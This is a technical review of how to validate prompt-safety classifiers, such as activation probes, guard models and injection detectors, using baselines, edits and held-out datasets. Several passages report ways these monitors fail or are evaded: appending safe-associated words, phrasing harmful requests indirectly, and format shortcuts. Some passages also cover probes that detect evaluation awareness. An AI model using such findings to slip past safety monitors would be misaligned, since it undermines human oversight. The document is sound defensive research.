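A logistic regression baseline had an AUC of 1.000 on both text versions, far above the probes. It was trained on four numbers: the step's position in the task, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length from the clean prompt for the same step. The last number alone separates the two classes, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. The baseline shows that a classifier could solve this test without reading the instructions. It doesn't show how the probes worked, because they had no clean prompt for comparison, and neither would a deployed monitor.

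In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues tested the text probes on harmless additions of roughly the same length as the injections. The probes tended to score the harmless text higher than the injections, with AUCs of 0.355 for accessibility text and 0.362 for tool outputs, although the second result is compatible with chance. A probe trained on both kinds of text injection also failed to detect the banners, with an AUC of 0.512. These results don't suggest that the probes had learned a general concept of a malicious instruction.

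### A score that disappeared on new prompts

A score on real labels far above the shuffled-label baseline does not guarantee that a classifier works on new prompts. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a small language model, Gemma 4 E2B, had answered a cooking question correctly. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least half the facts on a checklist. The probe used the activations at the last token of the answer. Its AUC was 0.683 in five-fold cross-validation on 100 questions. On 193 new questions, it was 0.509, or 0.516 with stronger regularization.

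Sadasivan did not report a shuffled-label run, but the formula for the standard deviation gives a rough idea of what it would have shown. For 58 correct and 42 incorrect answers, the standard deviation is

√(101 / (12 × 58 × 42)) ≈ 0.059,

so 0.683 is about 3.1 standard deviations above chance. Cross-validation can widen the spread. In Zare's data on Alzheimer's disease, the actual standard deviation was about 1.6 times the value from the formula. The same factor here would put 0.683 about two standard deviations above chance, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The probe would probably have passed a permutation test at the usual 5% level.

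For the new questions, the standard deviation is about 0.046, so 0.509 is indistinguishable from chance. Part of the original score may have been luck. A probe Sadasivan trained on the same 100 questions to predict a closely related label, a judge's rating of factual accuracy, had a cross-validated AUC of only 0.533.

The probe may also have learned something that held only for the first set of questions. Sadasivan describes both sets as coming from the same distribution, but the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%, a drop of almost five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. This drop would not lower the AUC by itself, but it suggests that the new questions were harder or their checklists stricter. If so, the correct and incorrect answers may also have been different from those in the first set. The experiment can't separate the effect of this shift on the AUC from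 bad luck or overfitting.

A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, provides only weak evidence of the failure. Its probe had an AUC of 0.519 on the new questions, but the model had answered only 9 of the 193 correctly. With so few positives, the AUC's standard deviation is about 0.10, so even a moderately useful probe could have scored this low.

### Random-direction controls

Researchers who study probes sometimes replace the probe's weights with a random direction instead of shuffling the labels. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this control for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. They built a direction for each layer by averaging the difference in activations between the prompts in 16 pairs. Both prompts in a pair had the same task, but one presented it as a request from a real user and the other as an evaluation.

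Heidari and colleagues tested an evaluation-awareness direction on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In all six language models, its AUC at the best layer was above 0.7. The AUC for random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, and the researchers concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

The control doesn't support that conclusion, because random directions have an average AUC of 0.5 on any two datasets. As with shuffled training labels, this is due to symmetry, since a random direction is exactly as likely as its opposite, which ranks the texts in reverse. The average would also be 0.5 on the corpus of jailbreaks and office emails, where a probe that detects email headers has an AUC of 1.0.

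Individual random directions also tend to score close to 0.5. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√*d*, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. A random direction therefore captures almost nothing of evaluation awareness, topic, style or length. The control can rule out the possibility that nearly any direction would separate the datasets, but it can't show which property the probe's direction measures.

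Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. They argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate, because the prompts in each of the 16 pairs are alike in those respects. Fitting the direction to these pairs instead of the two datasets gives some protection. But a direction built from well-matched pairs can still correlate with topic or length in other texts.

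One of their own results points to such a problem. When they averaged Nemotron3-49B's scores over all tokens, the AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3. The threshold and orientation they had set using mathematics and trivia benchmarks gave the wrong answer more often than not on MASK. A direction that measured only evaluation awareness should not reverse between benchmarks. A more demanding control would build directions from pairs of prompts that differ only in topic, style or length, and check whether any of these directions separates MASK from WildChat as well as the probe does.

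## Finding out which features a prompt classifier uses

A shuffled-label baseline can't distinguish a genuine signal from a shortcut, so a validator needs two other procedures to find out which features produce a high score. Surface-feature baselines show which cues the data contain, and edits that change one property of a text show whether the classifier responds to those cues.

### Training a surface-feature baseline

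1. Take the same training and test texts as for the safety classifier, with the same folds and grouping.
2. Convert each text into surface features, such as its length, counts of single words, counts of adjacent word pairs, or counts of short character sequences.
3. Fit a simple classifier to each set of features and compute its AUC on the test set.
4. If the input has several parts, train another baseline on each part alone. In a test where attackers hide injections in tool outputs, for example, a baseline that receives only the user's request should score 0.5. A higher score means that the requests give the label away.
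5. Apply the trained baselines, unchanged, to every other dataset used to test the classifier.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with four baselines of this kind. Three are logistic regressions on TF-IDF weights, which are high for terms that are frequent in one prompt but rare in the others. One uses single words, another uses words and word pairs, and the third uses sequences of three to five characters. The fourth baseline is the number of characters in the prompt. The probe is also a logistic regression, so it differs from the first three only in using activations instead of TF-IDF weights. The paper reports the best of the four baselines, so a weak baseline can't make the probe look better than it is.

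Naive Bayes is an even simpler classifier. It treats the words of a text as independent once the class is known and adds up the evidence from each:

score = ln( P(harmful) / P(benign) ) + Σ *n*(*w*) · ln( P(*w* | harmful) / P(*w* | benign) ),

where the sum runs over all words *w* and *n*(*w*) is the number of times *w* occurs in the text. If "bomb" makes up 20 of every 100,000 words in harmful prompts and 1 of every 100,000 in benign ones, each occurrence adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the score. It adds the same amount to a request for building instructions and to a question about bomb disposal in 1944.

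A high baseline score doesn't always mean the data is bad, because harmful requests do contain different words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF baselines had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. On sentiment, where context can reverse a word's meaning (as in "not bad"), the baseline scored 0.83 and a classifier based on activations scored 0.97. The sentiment test could therefore show an advantage from using activations, but the baselines' high scores on the safety tests left little room for improvement.

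Length needs its own baseline because it can be enough to separate the classes by itself. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests with different conversational personas. Response length alone had an AUC of 0.995 for Llama, and the probe beat the length baseline in only one of four model families.

### Earlier baselines in language inference and privacy research

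Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) popularized partial-input baselines. An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should do badly.

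A classifier that sees only the hypothesis, not the premise, often does well because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradictory hypothesis says that she is "not" taking money for them, and the neutral one adds a purpose, to help provide for her family. A classifier can learn such patterns by counting words and word pairs.

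Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis ignore the premise. On the SNLI dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was 70% accurate, and the full model, given both sentences, was 91% accurate. The researchers selected examples from two datasets that a hypothesis-only or word-count model had labelled correctly, then made 600 edits to the context by hand so that the correct label changed. The full model predicted the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. A word-count model was right on 16% of the edited examples in one dataset and 24% in the other.

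A high score from a partial-input baseline means that a model could ignore the rest of the input, but doesn't show that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call these baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and data.

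A baseline at chance doesn't prove the data are clean either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an artificial dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The two words together predict the label, but neither does alone. Both partial-input baselines therefore stay at chance, while a model that receives both sentences can score 100% without understanding them.

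Privacy researchers found similar problems in tests of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never used the model. These "blind" baselines beat the best reported attacks at least slightly on eight published datasets. In one of these, WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the other texts are pages about events after 2023. The best attack identified 43.2% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same rate, a rule based on the latest date in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

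Some of the other margins were tiny, such as an AUC of 79.9% against 79.6%. A word-count classifier can also score higher when related texts appear in both the training and test data. On excerpts from books, its AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when Das and colleagues kept each author's books entirely in one or the other. All of these baselines are discriminators, and their success shows that the datasets can't be used to establish whether an attack extracts anything from the model.

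### Editing one property of a text

An edit can change a suspected shortcut while the correct label stays the same, or change the correct label while the shortcut stays the same. With the earlier corpus of jailbreaks and office emails, the validator could make three edits:

| Edit | Correct label after the edit | Output of a classifier that uses only the header | Output of a classifier that uses the content |
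|---|---|---|---|
| Add an email header to a jailbreak | attack | benign | attack |
| Remove the header from an email | benign | attack | benign |
| Hide an injection in an email | attack | benign | attack |

The validator runs the classifier, without retraining it, on each original prompt and its edited version, then reports the change in score and the share of decisions that change. Confidence intervals should treat each pair as one unit.

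When an LLM writes the edits, it may also change style, length or fluency. The validator can control for this by asking the same LLM for a rewrite that leaves the suspected feature alone. If this rewrite changes the score as much as editing the feature does, the feature is not responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines judges that look for the error in an AI agent's record of actions. It avoids most of the problem by moving a single cue within the record and leaving the error where it was.

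### "False Sense of Security"

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied both procedures to probes that detect malicious prompts. Each probe was a support vector machine (a classifier that places the boundary between two classes where the gap is widest) trained on the last layer's activation at the last token. The training data combined one benign and one malicious dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a held-out 20% of the same data.

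Wang and colleagues trained probes for seven language models on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two malicious datasets. The probes did much worse on other data. They flagged 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

To find out whether the original task required activations, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words, word pairs and triples. With the same splits, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

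They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The paper's text describes the outcome inconsistently, but its tables show that the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure as well, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign data.

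| Model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

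The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on the original data. Replacing the support vector machine with a logistic regression or a small neural network barely changed the result on the rewrites. The language models themselves did far better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

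### How far these results support the conclusion

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The naive Bayes result alone doesn't establish this, because each class came from a single dataset, as in the corpus of jailbreaks and emails, and two classifiers with the same accuracy may use different features. Testing both classifiers on new data is more informative. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li and colleagues trained probes and a TF-IDF baseline to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to an external source. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886 and the baseline had 0.607, so these probes had learned something besides word frequencies.

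The low accuracy on HarmBench is also hard to interpret, because the test used one fixed threshold on a set that contains only harmful prompts. A probe may fail such a test because it no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, or because all its scores have moved and the threshold is in the wrong place. If *t* is the share of harmful prompts above the threshold and *f* is the share of benign prompts above it, then

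*t*(1 − *f*) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − *f*(1 − *t*).

The lower limit on the AUC counts the pairs that the threshold puts in the right order, and the upper limit excludes the pairs that it puts in the wrong order. One probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts, so its AUC for separating the two could be anything from 0 to 0.898. If the AUC were 0.898, a new threshold would correct much of the problem, but if it were 0.5, no threshold would help.

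The harmless rewrites provide stronger evidence. They keep the structure of an attack without the harm, and they usually score above the threshold. But the originals may still score higher than their rewrites, which would mean that the probe also responds to content. GPT-4o was also told to use harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb", so some of the sentences are odd, and this could itself affect the score.

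The probes may have recovered after paraphrasing just because the paraphrases no longer resembled the malicious training data. On unfamiliar datasets, they called most prompts benign, including most harmful ones. A validator should test this explanation by paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way. If the probe still flags them, it has kept some ability to detect harm, but if it passes them too, the recovery is weak evidence that it can recognise harmless text.

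### How guard models respond to wording

Fine-tuned guard models have similar weaknesses. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard and found that safe prompts are often questions and harmful prompts are often commands. The five terms most strongly associated with the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". They then built meaningless prompts from words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged these more often than prompts made of random words, and flagged more of them as the number of words grew. When words associated with the safe label were added to the end of 683 harmful prompts, the number accepted rose to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard.

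The keywords carry some useful information, though. Tasawong and colleagues estimated their effect by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and then subtracted that effect from WildGuard's score. When they subtracted the full effect of words associated with harmful prompts, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the true-positive rate fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

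In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied how openly a request states its aim. The data contain 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. LLM judges and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real chatbot users.

| Guard model | AUC, indirect | AUC, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, blunt |
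|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 1.00 | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 1.00 | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 0.96 | 59% | 76% |

Reporting both measures separates the two kinds of failure. WildGuard still ranked indirect requests well above benign prompts, but nearly half of the indirect requests fell below its threshold. Llama Guard 3 also lost much of its ability to rank indirect requests above benign prompts.

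The lower scores for indirect requests seem to be wrong, because many of these requests still drew harmful answers. The model Gemma-4-31B refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of the 344, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text the same. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests made the guard flag 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A shift computed from harmless requests alone worked almost as well, so the guard was responding to directness even when directness had nothing to do with harm. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of directness raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%.

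### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that predict whether a prompt is part of an evaluation or comes from a real user. As in the comparison of MASK with WildChat described earlier, the two classes usually differ in more than their purpose. Benchmark prompts have rigid formats, such as multiple choice, and user prompts are conversational. Devbunova separated the two properties with four datasets:

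| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | user prompts from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | first turns of dialogues from MuTual | original user prompts from ShareGPT |

The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard training used only the benchmark questions and the original user prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the user prompts. Devbunova therefore sampled user prompts to give both classes the same length distribution, which left 1,076 texts in each. Paired training used all four datasets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

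| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | Original user prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their format in every column. Rewriting the user prompts in a formal, academic tone while keeping their free form had almost no effect, so the probe relied on the template rather than the tone. The results were similar at other layers.

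DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the rewrites, sometimes filled in the answer as well as the question, and this partly hid the effect. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

The experiment shows convincingly that the standard probe depends on format. However, the 94.5% figure may not be an error rate. Users rarely type a question with four lettered options, so a model could reasonably take such a prompt for a test, wherever it came from.

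The success of paired training is also uncertain, because the datasets are only stand-ins for the conditions. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign of an evaluation, and these turns are shorter than the other texts, so the probe could reach 100% by recognizing MuTual. It could also recognize the rewritten prompts by DeepSeek's style, since DeepSeek wrote none of the real benchmark questions. The paired probe was tested on a held-out 20% of the same four datasets, so relying on either shortcut would not have lowered its score. If the split put an original prompt in training and its rewrite in the test set, their shared content would have helped too. Devbunova rewrote only prompts that fitted a benchmark format and tested only linear probes on one model. A stronger test would apply the paired probe to casual evaluations from a new source and to rewrites by a different model.

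### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Edits can also keep the topic fixed and change whether the request is harmful. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request asks for harmful help, such as deploying malware, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same subject, such as analysing malware during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

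The probes follow the method in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). The method takes the maximum of each activation dimension over all tokens, then projects the result onto the difference between the average harmful and average harmless prompt. Schwarz fitted the probes to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts. The broad test used more AdvBench prompts and the harmless part of XSTest. The table compares this test with the main set of 70 pairs.

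| Model | AUC, broad test | AUC, pairs | Harmless twins blocked | Balanced error, original threshold | Balanced error, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 98.6% | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 81.4% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 97.1% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 68.6% | 37% | 23% |

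Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so 50% is no better than guessing. A new threshold, chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, removed between a third and a half of the error, and the rest comes from poor ranking. The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a validator who used only XSTest would have missed the problem.

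Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The AUCs are lower than this because some topics score higher than others. Suppose one pair has scores of 9 for the harmful request and 8 for the harmless one, and another has 5 and 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmful request at 5 scores below the harmless one at 8, so the AUC is 0.75. A deployed classifier has one threshold for all topics, so it can't use the order within a pair.

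Two word-count baselines, both TF-IDF classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The probes' AUCs fell less, so the probes used some information about harm that word counts do not capture.

Schwarz also trained new probes on some of the pairs and tested them on others. Their AUCs were 0.980 to 0.995, which suggests that the activations contain the distinction and that the original probes missed it because of their training data. But TF-IDF classifiers trained in the same way reached about 0.95, so the pairs still contain surface cues. An automated judge found that the two requests had the same topic in 93% of pairs but the same form in only 72%. The pairs are also synthetic, so their false-positive rates don't estimate the rates on ordinary traffic.

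*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs. Each of its 208 pairs presents the same scenario, character for character, once with a rule that permits it and once with a rule that forbids it. A baseline that received only the scenario had an AUC of 0.49, as expected, and one based on simple cues in the rule had 0.71. An existing probe scored 0.502, which is chance level. Probes trained on these pairs reached 0.874 and 0.887, which should be compared with 0.71 rather than 0.5. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored near 0.5, but they could not have done better because they apply their own fixed policies and never received the rule.

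All of these tests replace easy benign examples with harder ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports a similar drop across languages. A classifier can reach a high AUC against clearly harmless prompts worded differently from the harmful ones, whether the representation of harm is weak or intact.

### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

A language model already filters prompts by refusing some of them, so its refusals are another baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 activation-based monitors with the refusals of 15 models. On held-out prompts from familiar sources, the monitors had AUCs of at least 0.998, and TF-IDF classifiers had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

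The main test used 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones included misspelled, persuasive and jailbreak versions, and the harmless ones included alarming phrases and jailbreak-style wrappers. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught.

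| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of the user's instruction | 31% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Latent Guard measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average harmful or the average harmless prompt. It beat refusal only when it used the activations just before the reply, where the model's decision to refuse may already be present. To check for this, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π(A) be the AUC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and define π(B) in the same way. If both monitors gave every prompt the same score, π(B) would equal 1 − π(A), because one model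 refuses exactly the prompts that the other answers. The quantity

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

is therefore zero for a score that depends only on the prompt, and positive when each monitor follows its own model. It was 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. For monitors at the end of the instruction, it was between 0.05 and 0.15.

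The better detector thus largely picks up the model's own decision about whether to refuse, before the model replies, so it will tend to miss harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which also accounts for part of the detector's advantage. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

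The activations at the end of the instruction had one clear advantage over text alone. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, a linear probe on these activations, trained on 2,000 examples per class, had an AUC 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier, with an improvement in all 15 models. The probe was also good at passing harmless prompts with alarming words, but with its threshold set on those prompts, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, whereas the models refused 4%.

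## Holding out whole datasets

With edits and surface-feature baselines, validators can find only the shortcuts they think to test. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't require them to guess the shortcut, because recognizing the sources in the training data doesn't help a classifier label a dataset it wasn't trained on.

### The procedure

1. Collect labelled datasets from several sources. Merge any that share a template or a method of construction, and remove texts that occur in more than one dataset.
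2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train the classifier on the others, and use only those to choose the layer, the settings and the threshold.
4. Score the dataset that was set aside, without adjusting anything.
5. Repeat for every dataset.
6. Report the result for each dataset next to the cross-validated result for the same texts, followed by the average and the spread.

The procedure tests a training method rather than the classifier that is finally deployed. Each run produces a different classifier, and the developer usually trains the deployed one on all the datasets.

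The first step matters because a file with a new name may still contain training examples. The BIPIA benchmark divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. Liu found at least 71 of the 125 strings from the training half in PIGuard's training data, but none from the test half. Excluding the training half lowered PIGuard's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Both halves came from the same generator, and the benchmark inserts their attacks into the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

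Holding out types of attack is a harder test than a random split. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector was 100% accurate on a random split and 75.5% accurate when three types of attack were missing from training. Some of that drop probably comes from losing near-copies of training prompts, because 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

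The validator can report an AUC for a dataset only if it contains both classes. A dataset with only attacks has a true-positive rate but no false-positive rate. One solution is to reserve a pool of benign texts from sources that no run trains on, and have each run's classifier score the pool along with that run's held-out attacks.

Large datasets can dominate an average over all texts, so the validator should also average the per-dataset results. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their company's detector on 16 public benchmarks with ordinary cross-validation and a single threshold. It caught 95.4% of all attacks, but its average detection rate across benchmarks was 92.7%.

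If a developer chooses the threshold or the layer on the held-out dataset, that dataset no longer tests the classifier on unseen data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compares ways of choosing settings for models that must work on new kinds of data, calls this "oracle" selection. The developer can instead leave out each of the training datasets in turn and choose the settings that do best on average across the left-out datasets. With 17 datasets, this takes 17 × 16 = 272 training runs for every setting tried, which is feasible for a linear probe but rarely for a guard model. A developer of a guard model might instead hold out three or four groups of related datasets.

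### "When Benchmarks Lie"

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts. The data were 105,034 prompts from 17 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The datasets included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a secret password, and several sets of benign prompts. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

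The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the scores, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of attack-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, although all three had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation. Fomin chose the layer for each model by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so these gaps may be slightly too small.

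The table compares accuracy on the six official test sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training.

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
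| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy averaged 80.6% across all 17 datasets, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The probe flagged 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none of them. The 98.9% is hard to interpret because none of the benign datasets contains tool calls, and the probe may just have treated an unfamiliar format as malicious.

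*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, against about 1 point across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy more than the type of probe did. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 29 datasets has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a validator comparing two classifiers should compare them dataset by dataset.

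### Identifying the source dataset

Fomin's dataset classifier is a logistic regression that extends the two-dataset discriminator to many datasets. It identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using raw activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features. Always guessing the largest dataset would give about 14%.

Torralba and Efros ran the same experiment on images in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated it with larger and more varied datasets, and modern networks still identified which dataset an image came from with high accuracy. Greater variety within each dataset therefore doesn't make an image's source hard to recognize.

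A high score shows that information about the source is available, but not that the safety probe uses it. Fomin looked for evidence of use in the probe's coefficients. Let *w*ⱼ be the coefficient of feature *j* when the probe trains on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe. The coefficient is 2.1 when the probe is trained without Enron, 1.8 without LLMail's email injections, and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios to the full coefficient are 1.05, 0.90 and 0.15, so the retention is 0.15. The feature mattered almost entirely because of Mosscap.

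Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 were for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and for Llama it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts also fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so comparing firing rates would not have exposed them.

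A feature with low retention can still be relevant to safety. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts and is the only source of password-extraction attacks. A feature that detected requests for a password would lose most of its coefficient without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt about a secret password, and a feature that recognized this system prompt would have equally low retention. Telling the two apart requires matched examples, such as harmless questions asked under the same system prompt.

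### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

If shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve results on new datasets. Fomin set the 14 flagged features to zero and retrained. The mean AUC over the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav.

In another experiment, Fomin took the 16 directions in activation space that the dataset classifier relied on most and removed them from every activation vector *h*:

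*h*′ = *h* − *U U*ᵀ*h*,

where the columns of *U* are the 16 directions. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions instead changed it by only −0.02 points on average over ten trials. The 16 directions also contained 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. If they had carried information only about the source, removing them should not have hurt, so they probably carry some information about attacks too.

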